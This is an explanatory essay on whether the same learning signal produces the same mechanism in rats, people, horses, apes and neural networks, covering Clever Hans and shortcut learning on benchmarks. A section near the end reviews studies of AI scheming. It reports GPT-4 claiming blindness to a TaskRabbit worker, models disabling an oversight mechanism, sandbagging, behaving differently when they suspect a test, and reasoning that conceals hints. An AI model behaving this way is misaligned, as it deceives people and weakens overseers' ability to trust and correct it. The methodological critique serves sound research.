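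The evidence for this effect of overtraining is mixed. *A Sequential Sampling Approach* describes it as repeatedly replicated, but *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites many studies in which actions did not become habits even after extensive training, including a classic one in which rats learned two actions for two different foods. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes experiments in which Thrailkill and colleagues let rats earn pellets only while a tone sounded. Devaluation still made the rats press less after 4, 22 or even 66 sessions. The rate of reward may matter too. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats were sensitive to devaluation if food had become available every 90 seconds on average, but not if it had become available every 15 seconds.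 The rats on the faster schedule had also received more food in total, so that experiment alone does not separate the effect of reward rate from the effect of total reward.

Most attempts to find the effect in people have failed. Tricomi and colleagues did find it. Their volunteers pressed keys to earn two snacks, for one day or for three, and then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit and colleagues, 2018) reported five failures to induce habits, including attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment, and two other groups failed as well. Those two groups found that most participants kept pressing after either amount of training, and suggested that the task produces habits within a day.

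Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, since they didn't have to eat it on the spot and could save it for later. The researchers therefore used money instead, and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. Among 107 students, three days of training produced no more habit than one day did, and most students stopped pressing when it lost them money. Those who carried on were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. An apparent habit can therefore be an action aimed at a goal the experimenter overlooked.

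*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three more experiments, in which the reward kept its value but pressing now made it less likely. Three days of overtraining again made no difference. People do show habits when experimenters force them to respond very quickly, but the same people act on their goals when they have more time to prepare. One person can evidently have both mechanisms for the same task.

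The amount of training therefore does not reliably determine whether behaviour is goal-directed or habitual, and the textbook example is weaker than it once seemed. Where every group stayed goal-directed, the results even favour the premise that similar signals produce similar mechanisms. But the rats' results seem to vary with how many actions they learned, whether a tone signalled when food was available and how often food came. Describing the signal in all these experiments as "food for pressing" leaves out these features, which may have determined what the rats acquired.

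### Learning inside a trained network

A learning signal can also produce a mechanism that learns, which researchers call meta-learning. In *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System*, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself so it can carry information from one moment to the next. Its inputs included its last action and the reward that followed. In one task, it chose between two options with different probabilities of reward, which changed from episode to episode.

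A standard reward-driven rule slowly adjusted a network's weights over many episodes, and then the researchers froze them. In each new episode, the network still tried both options and came to prefer the better one. Because the weights could not change, this learning had to happen in the network's activity.

The faster kind of learning doesn't have to resemble the rule that produced it. Here, the rule strengthened actions that had led to reward, without representing how actions lead to outcomes. Yet on a task designed to detect such a representation, the trained network chose as if it had one, much as a goal-directed rat does. Someone who inferred the network's way of learning from its training signal would have been wrong.

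Language models learn in a similar way from their prompts. If a prompt pairs "strawberry" with "red" and "banana" with "yellow", a model can often supply the colour of a plum, although none of its weights change. This is called in-context learning, and the slower adjustment of weights is called in-weight learning. People learn a category better from blocks of related examples when a simple rule defines it, but better from examples in mixed order when no simple rule is available. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) asked whether the two kinds of learning together could explain this difference.

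Russin and colleagues used 64 items that varied on two dimensions, much like the pigeons' striped discs. A network that could learn only by changing its weights always did better with mixed examples, because in blocks it forgot one category while learning the other. Another network was first trained on many rule-based tasks. With its weights then frozen, it could learn new rules from a few examples, and did better in blocks. When the researchers let this network change its weights as well, it showed both human patterns. It made few errors when it could infer the rule from context, so its weights hardly changed. Without a simple rule, it made many errors and learned mainly by changing its weights.

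The same interaction explains a trade-off in memory. When the researchers disrupted the network's access to earlier examples, it learned more slowly and made more errors, but it later retained more when the examples were no longer available. People who learn with a heavier load on working memory also tend to retain more.

Another task used coloured animals, where the colour gave one coordinate of a location and the animal gave the other. After seeing 9 of the 25 combinations, 47 of 58 people worked out the rest when related examples came in blocks, compared with 36 of 60 when the examples were mixed. According to Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning*, the network could also work out the unseen combinations after practising on 12,000 similar tasks.

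The networks matched people partly because their practice tasks had simple rules and came in blocks. The language models Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also did better with blocks without such practice, but they had learned from human writing, which may favour that order. The networks still show that one error signal can produce two kinds of learning with almost opposite properties. It is still unclear whether people's two kinds of learning arise in the same way.

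### Rule or memory

The examples a learner receives can determine which of these strategies it adopts. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, gave people and small transformers the same task. Seven images and seven digits alternated around a ring, and an image in the middle matched one of the images on the ring. The answer was always the digit three steps clockwise from the matching image. A learner could discover this rule or memorise which digit went with which image.

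All learners received feedback on every training trial, and the groups differed only in how often each image appeared. In uniform training, every image was equally common, while in the most skewed training, one image accounted for 92 per cent of the trials. People in all groups reached similar accuracy by the end. The learners were then tested without feedback. They could solve new images only by using the rule, and could solve a familiar image among unfamiliar ones only by remembering it. Guessing would give about 10 per cent accuracy.

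| Training | Learner | Correct when the rule was needed | Correct when memory was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | People | 86% | 7% |
| Uniform | Transformers | About 100% | Chance |
| Most skewed | People | 17% | 97% |
| Most skewed | Transformers | About 10% | Near 100% |

Learners that received the same kind of feedback and did equally well in training had thus learned quite different things. But people and transformers responded to the change in experience in the same way, and both switched strategy at about the same degree of skew. This is much better evidence of similarity than a shared signal, because it shows how each learner changes with its experience.

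Transformers and people also took similar steps. Transformers use attention, an operation that determines how much each part of the input contributes to the processing of another part. In a transformer that had learned the rule, one attention head (a unit that performs this operation) connected each image with its digit, and another found the image that matched the one in the middle. To follow people's steps, the researchers blurred the display and let participants uncover small areas with a mouse. Participants searched for the matching image and then moved to its digit. The transformer connected all seven images with their digits at once, but people did this only for the image they needed.

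People who saw varied images first and repetitive ones later kept the rule, but transformers trained in the same order lost it. Two older kinds of network handled the training trials easily but never learned the rule, even from uniform examples. What was learned therefore depended on starting structure as well as experience, and neither effect would have been visible in the training scores.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

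Researchers can look for the algorithm more directly in small networks trained on arithmetic. Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where three hours after ten is one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add numbers on a clock with 59 positions. The networks had the same training set and measure of error, and many learned to arrange the numbers in a circle.

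In what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm, the network adds angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1.

The Pizza algorithm instead finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 15°. For 12 and 1 it also lies at 15°, and for 5 and 8 it lies at 195°, directly across the centre. All pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line.

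Both algorithms give every possible answer c a score. With w as the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest for the correct answer, but the Pizza score is also multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. That distance is 0.97 for 12 and 1 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. It is zero for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, so every answer gets the same score. A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. In one network, 33 per cent of answers were correct with a single circle and 91 per cent with three.

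The Pizza algorithm is thus detectable, since a network using it should give the right answer a score that depends on the difference between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale from 0, where the difference matters most, to 1, where it does not matter. The value was 0.17 for a network with fixed, uniform attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. As they strengthened attention, networks shifted from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks shifted only at higher attention strengths. All the networks in this comparison were perfectly accurate.

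This became a standard example of small design changes leading to different algorithms, but later work has undermined it. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler ones all follow one general plan. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons responds to a different but overlapping set of possible answers, and the correct answer is the only one in all the sets.

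In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then questioned whether the two designs differ even in detail. Across hundreds of trained networks, the first-layer activity of both designs formed nearly the same disc, the shape the Pizza algorithm implies. The first-layer activity of the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released did too. On a measure where 0 means identical, the two designs differed by about 0.02, while each differed by 0.10 to 0.12 from a simpler network that just adds its inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

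A network that received its two inputs side by side, instead of added together, did form a different shape, but the disc is a flattened version of that shape, and the later layers produced much the same result. So the best-known case against convergence is now fairly good evidence for it, at least on this one task. Zhong's scores still show that two networks can differ measurably in their outputs while sharing a general plan.

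Recent work on other tasks still finds differences between equally successful networks. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a running count was odd or even, and all 30 were perfectly accurate. To find which units carried the answer, the study gave a network one input, replaced the activity of a few units with activity from another input, and checked whether the output changed accordingly. The smallest set that reliably carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

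He and colleagues also tested small language models on working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. OpenAI's GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to carry the answer, while five models with the same architecture, trained with one recipe from different random weights, needed two. Despite this difference, the models may all use the same algorithm, with some using more heads to carry it out. The count also depends on how reliable a set of heads must be to qualify. With a stricter threshold, some of the five models needed three heads as well.

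Even a single model may handle one task in several ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) identified the parts of a model responsible for one version of a task and checked whether they also explained its behaviour on other versions. In fewer than half of the pairs of versions tested, they did. The versions of an arithmetic task, however, did not divide into separate mechanisms. A model may therefore have no single mechanism for a task, in which case there is no single answer to whether a person uses the same one.

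### Good answers from untidy representations

Training might also produce a network that gives the right output but has poorly organised representations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) proposes that conventional training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network handles a single regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. A network that draws a face might, for instance, store the left and right halves separately, so that widening one eye leaves the other unchanged. Widening the eye might also shift the mouth, because the two are entangled.

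Visitors to the website Picbreeder selected images they liked, and small networks evolved to produce new ones. Kumar and colleagues trained other networks in the conventional way to draw the same images. The outputs were essentially identical, but the evolved networks had much more orderly internal activity. This shows that even a perfect output reveals little about how a network organises what it has learned. The comparison does not test whether one signal leads to one mechanism, because the two sets of networks learned from different signals by different rules.

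The proposal is still a hypothesis about large models, because the demonstration used small networks that each drew one picture. The separate mechanisms described above for versions of one task are roughly what we would expect from fracture, but there could also be good reasons for a model to treat the versions differently. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) tries to address the problem by adding a second learning signal that rewards regular internal patterns, which would be unnecessary if conventional training reliably produced well-organised representations.

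### The case for convergence

Huh and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for the opposing view, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if they differ in architecture, training data or type of input. The name refers to Plato's idea that what we observe is a shadow of a single underlying reality. Besides measurements, they offered three reasons to expect convergence: a network that must do many tasks has fewer solutions available, a larger network is more likely to find a solution that others also find, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

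The main evidence that models converge on similar representations comes from comparing each item's nearest neighbours. Researchers give two networks the same items and list, for each item, the ten others that each network represents most similarly. If the two lists for "otter" share four items, the overlap for "otter" is 0.4. Huh and colleagues found that average overlap rises as models improve, even between image models and text models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but acknowledges that nobody agrees on what the models converge to.

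What the evidence shows depends on how similarity is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) estimates how much similarity would arise by chance. A researcher can do this by shuffling one network's items so that they no longer correspond to the other's, then measuring again. Chance matters because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and large networks have many layers, which gives more opportunities for a high score.

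*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that the correction largely removed the upward trend from measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. Networks still showed a trend towards sharing the same neighbours, but their agreement on the distances between those neighbours did not increase. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a more limited "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only on local neighbourhoods.

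Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best score among many layers can itself make a trend disappear, so convergence on the overall arrangement remains an open question. The philosophical part of the hypothesis has less support than either version of the statistical part. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even if models form a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data, it does not follow that they approach a single underlying reality.

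The finding about neighbours is useful but limited evidence for similar cognition, because a shared representation does not imply a shared algorithm. Many models also learn from similar internet material, so we cannot attribute their agreement to the learning signal alone.

### When convergence is more likely

Learners should converge more often when a task has few good solutions. Modular addition has a rigid structure, and the networks' methods turned out to be more similar than they first appeared. In the ring task, memory and the rule worked equally well during training, so success in training could not determine which one a learner would acquire. An experimenter can narrow the options by including cases that only one method solves, and Huh and colleagues expect broad training to have a similar effect.

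Similar experience also makes convergence more likely, but it must be similar in details that descriptions of the learning signal usually omit. For example, people and transformers acquired the same strategy when they saw the same mixture of common and rare images. The order of training also mattered, but only for some learners, so identical training can affect learners differently.

The learners must also start with structures that make the same solutions easy to reach. The transformers could find the rule because attention lets them use one item to look up another. The older networks in that experiment, which lacked attention, failed. People presumably do this lookup with a different mechanism, so learners don't need to share an architecture as long as each can carry out the required operation.

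Finally, mechanisms look more alike when they are described more generally. Two networks may use the same general method for modular addition with differently shaped representations, or one may carry an answer in two attention heads while the other carries the same answer in three. Evidence that two networks share a general method therefore does not support predictions about errors that depend on the details.

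## Clever Hans and right answers reached through the wrong cue

Researchers designed the experiments on rats and networks to find out what a learning signal doesn't determine about how a learner solves a task. Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, ran a similar experiment by accident. For about four years he taught his horse Hans arithmetic much as a school teaches children, rewarding right answers with bread or carrots. Hans learned to give right answers, but he did it by watching the person who asked. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst (1911), describes the experiments that revealed this.

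### Four years of lessons

Von Osten started with one wooden pin. He said "one" and guided the horse's right forefoot through one tap, then did the same with two pins, and so on. To teach the word "and", he set up five pins and covered three with a cloth. Hans tapped twice. Von Osten then lifted the cloth, Hans tapped three more times, and von Osten said "and three".

When Hans began to solve sums he had never practised, von Osten concluded that the horse understood numbers. New sums are a sensible control, because a horse that had memorised particular sums would fail them. But they can't rule out that the horse was following a cue from the questioner, which would work equally well on new sums.

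By 1904 Hans seemed able to add fractions, tell the date, spell and name musical notes. Asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. That September thirteen men, including a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, looked for tricks and found none. Hans could also answer strangers correctly while his owner, von Osten, was away, which made fraud by von Osten very unlikely. Many people took this as proof that the horse could think, but it did not rule out unintended signals. Stumpf began a second investigation that autumn, and Pfungst carried out the experiments.

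### Questions that nobody else could answer

Pfungst first arranged trials in which nobody present knew the answer. For example, he showed Hans a number on a card that no person could see. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. Pfungst alternated these with trials in which the questioner knew the answer.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
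|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

These results rule out reading, counting and calculation as explanations of Hans's success. They also rule out tiredness and stubbornness, which von Osten blamed for failures, because Hans would have had to turn stubborn on almost exactly the trials where the questioner did not know the answer. Another test counted against a third popular theory, that Hans had an extraordinary memory. Someone told him a number or a weekday, and a questioner who had not heard it then asked him for it. He was right in only two of ten trials.

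The calendar test shows how strict this control has to be. Hans gave the correct weekday for 4 of 14 dates, which looks better than guessing, but in all four cases his groom had been standing nearby and had known the answer.

### Finding the cue

Hans therefore depended on somebody who knew the answer, but he might have been seeing, hearing or smelling the cue. To test vision, Pfungst fitted him with blinders. Hans tried hard to see the questioner, and the first pair was so small that he could sometimes look round the edge, so Pfungst counted the doubtful trials separately.

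| | Questioner hidden | Doubtful | Questioner visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small blinders | 24% of 25 correct | 72% of 39 correct | 82% of 44 correct |
| Large blinders | 6% of 35 correct | 18% of 11 correct | 89% of 56 correct |

Hans wore the large blinders whether or not he could see the questioner, so discomfort cannot explain why he failed only when the questioner was out of sight. With the small blinders, it was sometimes unclear whether he could see the questioner. Von Osten counted those trials as ones in which the questioner was hidden, and on that count Hans got about 34 of 64 right, or 53 per cent, apparently without seeing anybody. A control that does not fully block a cue can make the cue look unnecessary when the animal is still using it.

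Hans did not rely on hearing when he tapped out his answers. He answered silent questions just as well as spoken ones, and shouts of "Wrong!" rarely interrupted him. The questioner's breathing made no difference either.

Pfungst finally saw the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the correct number, von Osten's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped.

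The questioner's head might have moved because the horse had stopped tapping, rather than the other way round. To check the order, one observer timed the head and another timed the hoof, using stopwatches that measured fifths of a second. The head usually moved first when the questioner was Pfungst or Carl Georg Schillings, a traveller and zoologist who regularly questioned Hans. The results for von Osten were less clear because his movements were so small. In one early series of eight trials, the recorded order was the opposite every time. Later series mostly gave the expected order, and Pfungst attributed the improvement to the observers' practice.

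Pfungst also tested Hans by making the movements on purpose. Without these tests, doubt about von Osten would have been reasonable. When Pfungst lowered his head without asking anything, Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 trials. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4, Hans tapped 14 if Pfungst waited that long. The cue controlled the answer even when it contradicted the question.

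The horse's mistakes also fitted this explanation. Hans was often off by one, as a child who miscounts might be, but this happened because the questioner relaxed a tap too early or too late. In Pfungst's own trials, Hans gave the number 7 correctly 53 per cent of the time in the first half and 96 per cent in the second, because Pfungst had learned to concentrate.

Fetching coloured cloths gave an even clearer signature. Von Osten turned his body towards the cloth he wanted, and when Hans brought the wrong one, it was the neighbour of the right one in 73 per cent of 63 errors. A horse that confused colours should have mixed up similar colours wherever they lay. (In this task Hans also used sound, and kept moving along the row for as long as von Osten called out.)

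### Pfungst plays the horse

Pfungst then took the horse's part in a laboratory. Twenty-five people, one at a time, concentrated on a number or a simple sum while he tapped with his right hand and watched for a sign to stop. All but two made the same kind of involuntary movement he had seen in the courtyard, and very few noticed it. With the best subjects, Pfungst could tell the number and whether they had thought of 5 as 3 plus 2 or as 2 plus 3. In another experiment, twelve people thought of words such as "up", "left" or "no", and he identified the word in 73 per cent of 350 trials.

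A person who watched only the questioner's head could therefore give the same answers as the horse without doing any arithmetic. Most questioners gave the signals without knowing it, which made von Osten's honesty easier to believe.

To measure the movements, Pfungst connected the subject's head to levers that drew on a revolving drum and could register a tenth of a millimetre. Across forty recordings from four people, the upward jerk averaged one millimetre. He estimated that von Osten's was at most a fifth of a millimetre, though he never measured von Osten with the apparatus. Pfungst reacted to the jerk after about 0.3 seconds, and he estimated the same reaction time for Hans.

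Pfungst also found that the questioner could learn from the guesser without noticing. He raised his arm whenever he thought a subject had "left" in mind and lowered it for "right". One man's eyes at first moved left and right with the words. After seven trials they moved up for "left" and down for "right" almost every time, and the man was unaware of the change. Similarly, Pfungst and Schillings had both picked up Hans's way of shaking his head for "no" and then unknowingly cued him with it.

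### What the carrots rewarded

According to Pfungst, arithmetic lessons taught Hans to watch von Osten's head because it always moved at the right tap, while the pins, balls and spoken numbers kept changing. Hans got a carrot if he stopped at that tap, so every reward for a correct answer was also a reward for stopping at the movement. As the lessons went better, von Osten grew less excited and moved less, and Hans gradually learned to respond to smaller movements.

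This account is a reconstruction, since nobody had watched the early lessons for the cue. But it resembles the ring task, in which memory and the rule scored equally well in training. Blocking may also explain why years of further lessons did not help, since Hans had little left to learn from the pins once the head movement reliably predicted a carrot.

Von Osten's horse received much the same lessons and learning signal as a schoolchild. The argument from signals to cognition fails at the third premise in this case because the learners differed in other ways that mattered a great deal. A child already has language and can understand what the pins are for, while a horse notices tiny movements that most people miss.

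The experiments show that Hans had not learned to count, which is weaker than showing that no horse could. He had an easier way to earn carrots, so he never needed to. Stumpf therefore drew too strong a conclusion when he took von Osten's failure as support for the old view that animals, at least up to the hoofed ones, cannot think in concepts. Pfungst was more careful and warned against generalising from one domesticated animal.

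### Apes that learned to sign

Researchers who taught sign language to apes faced a harder version of the problem, because they lived with their animals and had no agreed list of right answers. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) recounts their work. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a chimpanzee, Washoe, almost like a child. She learned 132 signs over the first few years, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Francine Patterson's gorilla, Koko, learned over 1,000 signs and combined some to describe new objects. In 1978 Patterson declared that "language is no longer the exclusive domain of man".

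Washoe's "water bird" shows why anecdotes are hard to interpret. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have named the water and then the bird. To tell which, we would need to know how often she produced other pairs of signs, including pairs that made no sense.

Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to confirm the claims with his own chimpanzee, Nim. He recorded Nim's exchanges with his trainers and analysed the signs statistically. The recordings showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the appropriate signs. Nim's longest utterances also looked more like persistent requests than sentences. One was sixteen signs long and consisted of repeated demands for an orange.

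These are two different rival explanations, and each needs its own test. If teachers prompt the signs, an ape should do badly with someone who does not know the answer, as Hans did. If the ape produces any signs that have brought food before, it may need no prompting, but the order of its signs should carry little meaning. Terrace's analysis is strong evidence about Nim. It is weaker evidence about Washoe and Koko, who had different teachers and different training, although it does show what their teachers needed to rule out. (Summerfield and colleagues say that Hans's trainer cued him by breathing out, but Pfungst's tests exclude this.)

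Defenders of ape language research often point to Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to use a symbol keyboard largely by watching his adoptive mother's lessons. In the late 1980s Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues tested whether he understood spoken English. They gave him 660 requests and, on many trials, hid the speaker behind a one-way mirror. Kanzi carried out about seven in ten correctly, slightly more than a two-year-old girl did.

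Hiding the speaker rules out the kind of cue Hans used, so this is much better evidence than a list of remarkable signs. But its scope is narrower, because it concerns understanding requests, whereas Terrace's main doubts were about producing sentences. A listener can also guess many requests from the important words alone, so the most informative requests are pairs that use the same words in a different order.

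### Shortcuts in trained networks

Machine-learning researchers have named a common failure of neural networks after Hans. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), when several features of the data predict the right answer, networks tend to rely on the simple, easy-to-fit ones. A network can therefore be very accurate without having learned a valid way to do the task, which researchers call shortcut learning.

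*All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes a medical example in which Haynes and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and then covered the lungs in the images. Some of the networks did just as well as before, so they must have been using something else in the picture. This control removed the information a doctor would need, whereas Pfungst's blinders removed the suspected cue, and Hans stopped answering correctly.

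Language models raise a similar worry, because developers often compare them on benchmarks, large sets of test questions with known answers. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) asked whether simple features of the text could reveal the answers to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained a basic statistical classifier on part of each benchmark, using single words, pairs of neighbouring words or measures of readability. The classifier could not reason about law or spatial relations, so any success had to come from regularities in the wording.

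They scored the classifier with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (observed accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) / (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

For example, if chance gives 50 per cent and the classifier gets 80 per cent right, kappa is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Pacchiardi and colleagues counted agreement as detectable at a kappa of 0.2, and kappa exceeded that level on 9 of the 19 benchmarks. On two of them, one about corporate lobbying and one about spatial inference, it was consistently above 0.6.

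These figures show that the benchmarks contained usable cues, but not whether language models used them. Models from four companies, including OpenAI and Meta, tended to do better on the questions that the classifier also got right, but the evidence fell just short of statistical significance. Those questions may also have been easier. The classifier had learned from the benchmark's own answers, so a language model would have to learn the same regularities some other way, such as by seeing the questions in its training text. Pacchiardi and colleagues call their findings on this point inconclusive.

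More recently, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tested three strong 2025 models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) in *BenchMarker* by giving them the answer options without the question. Suppose the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other three do not break down naturally, infer that the missing question is about recycling, and choose the can for that reason.

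Only the first method is a worrying shortcut, since the second recovers the question and answers it. To separate them, Balepur and colleagues also asked the models to guess the missing question. They flagged an item if most models chose the right option but the guessed question did not match the real one. In one benchmark, 21 per cent of items had such shortcuts. GPT-5 decided whether the questions matched, and it agreed with human judges on 82 per cent of a validation set. Calling every item sound would have matched the judges on 64 per cent, so the method is useful but not precise.

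This improves on the 2024 study by distinguishing reliance on a superficial cue from sensible inference. It also shows that success without the supposedly necessary information need not depend on such a cue. Larger models may be somewhat less prone to using superficial cues. *Chimera* (2025), which tested models that handle both images and text, found that the larger ones relied less on patterns in the wording of questions and options.

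### Are studies of scheming repeating the mistake?

Summerfield and colleagues used the story of the apes to warn about research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They take the possibility seriously, but argue that many studies of it rely on anecdotes and lack both control conditions and a clear standard for what would count as evidence.

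In a famous example, OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a visual puzzle for it. Retellings often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had to browse the web on the model's behalf. In another experiment, researchers instructed models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some of them disabled an oversight mechanism. Without a comparison with a milder instruction, nobody can tell how much of the behaviour came from the instruction. The researcher's prompt may have partly cued the behaviour, as von Osten's head movements cued Hans's answers.

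A researcher who had taken part in several of the criticised studies accepted much of this in a published reply, but argued that the need for controls depends on a study's purpose. Controls are essential for estimating how often a model would misbehave in practice. They matter less for showing that a model is capable of something, and least for showing that a safety method can fail, because a single failure disproves the claim that the method always works. The researcher also suggested that early ape language research may have been closer to the truth than Summerfield and colleagues allow.

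The point about single failures is right, but the point about capability needs more care, because Hans also gave demonstrations that looked far too sophisticated to be luck. The rival explanation that mattered was that he was following a cue, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not have ruled it out. Some scheming studies do include suitable comparisons. Summerfield and colleagues describe one in which a model gave wrong answers when instructed to hide dangerous knowledge but correct answers under control instructions, which shows that it had the knowledge and could withhold it.

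The two sides disagree most about words such as "believes" and "wants". Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster reveals little about the actor's own desires. The reply uses the same comparison to argue that if a model plays characters, beliefs and desires may be the best way to describe the character, which is what users mostly deal with. Both could be right, since a description that predicts how the character behaves in one scenario may fail in another, and only varying the scenario can show how far the description holds.

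### Models that suspect a test

Hans's questioners did not know they were giving him cues, and people who test AI models may also give cues unknowingly. When researchers showed models records of conversations, the models could distinguish tests from ordinary use with high sensitivity. Some models have also written in their reasoning that they might be in a test.

This resembles Hans's sensitivity to his questioner in that both learners pick up cues that the tester did not mean to give. Good behaviour during the test may therefore not continue outside it.

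But the cues carry different information. Von Osten's head movements showed Hans when to stop tapping, which was all he needed to answer correctly, while a model that suspects a test still has to work out what to do. Hans also needed no concept of a test, whereas these models explicitly considered whether they were being tested. Using a questioner who didn't know the answer removed Hans's cue, but it would not work here because a scenario can look artificial no matter how little the person running it knows.

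If a model says it suspects a test, that does not show that the suspicion changed its behaviour. Nor does it show how well the model can tell tests from ordinary use, since it might suspect a test just as often in both. To find out whether the suspicion affects behaviour, researchers could make the same scenario more or less realistic, or suppress the suspicion inside the model, and see whether the model acts differently.

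### When a cue explains success

The Hans case does not justify dismissing every success for which someone can find a possible cue. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51 per cent accuracy on a benchmark of questions about images for a model that saw the ten answer options but neither the image nor the question. Guessing would give about 10 per cent. The paper points out that a model need not use such a shortcut when it can also see the question. Similarly, a pupil who could guess half the answers in a quiz from the options may still read the questions and know the subject.

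A cue explains a success only if removing the cue removes the success. Adding a misleading cue is also informative, as when Pfungst stayed bent over and made Hans tap 14 for 3 plus 4. Researchers have similarly tested language models by adding hints about the answer to test questions. The models frequently switched to the suggested answer, but their written reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. So a model's account of how it reached an answer cannot replace the experiment, just as von Osten's sincere account of how Hans reached his answers could not.

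Removing the cue must also leave the rest of the task intact. Pfungst could check this because Hans answered well in blinders whenever he could see the questioner. Benchmark designers have found this harder. MMLU-Pro, a revision of a widely used benchmark, added wrong options written by a language model to make guessing harder. Scores fell, but Balepur and colleagues found that the revision had also introduced implausible options and questions with more than one correct answer. A model could therefore score lower on the new version even if it had never used a shortcut on the old one.

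## Morgan's canon and the burden of proof

Pfungst could settle what Hans was doing because his experiments separated arithmetic from cue-reading. Often nobody has found such an experiment yet, so researchers must decide what to believe in the meantime and which side must provide more evidence. Comparative psychologists have usually used Morgan's canon to decide this, which the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published in 1894.

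### What Morgan meant

Morgan wrote in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* that we may never attribute an action to a "higher psychical faculty" if we could attribute it to "one which stands lower in the psychological scale". In the 1903 edition he added that this does not rule out a higher explanation if there is already independent evidence that the animal has the higher process. For example, if other tests had shown that a dog understood latches, a researcher could cite that understanding to explain how it opened a new gate, even though trial and error could also explain it.

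Much of the evidence about animal minds at the time was anecdotal. In one anecdote, an orangutan untied three knots that made a rope too short to reach a key, and the witness reported that the animal had recognised "the nature of the obstacle to his desires". According to Fitzpatrick and Goodrich's *Building a science of animal minds*, Morgan objected that the witness had observed the untying but only inferred the recognition.

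Morgan's dog, Tony, learned to open a gate by lifting the latch with his head. Anyone who saw only the finished trick might have thought Tony understood the latch, but Morgan had watched from the beginning and knew the trick had started as a lucky accident. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich therefore read the canon mainly as a call to study how behaviour develops, and less as a rule for choosing between explanations. Morgan also held sceptics to this standard, pointing out that Thorndike's puzzle boxes hid the bolt and part of the string. Cats had little chance to understand how the boxes worked, so their behaviour there was poor evidence that cats cannot reason.

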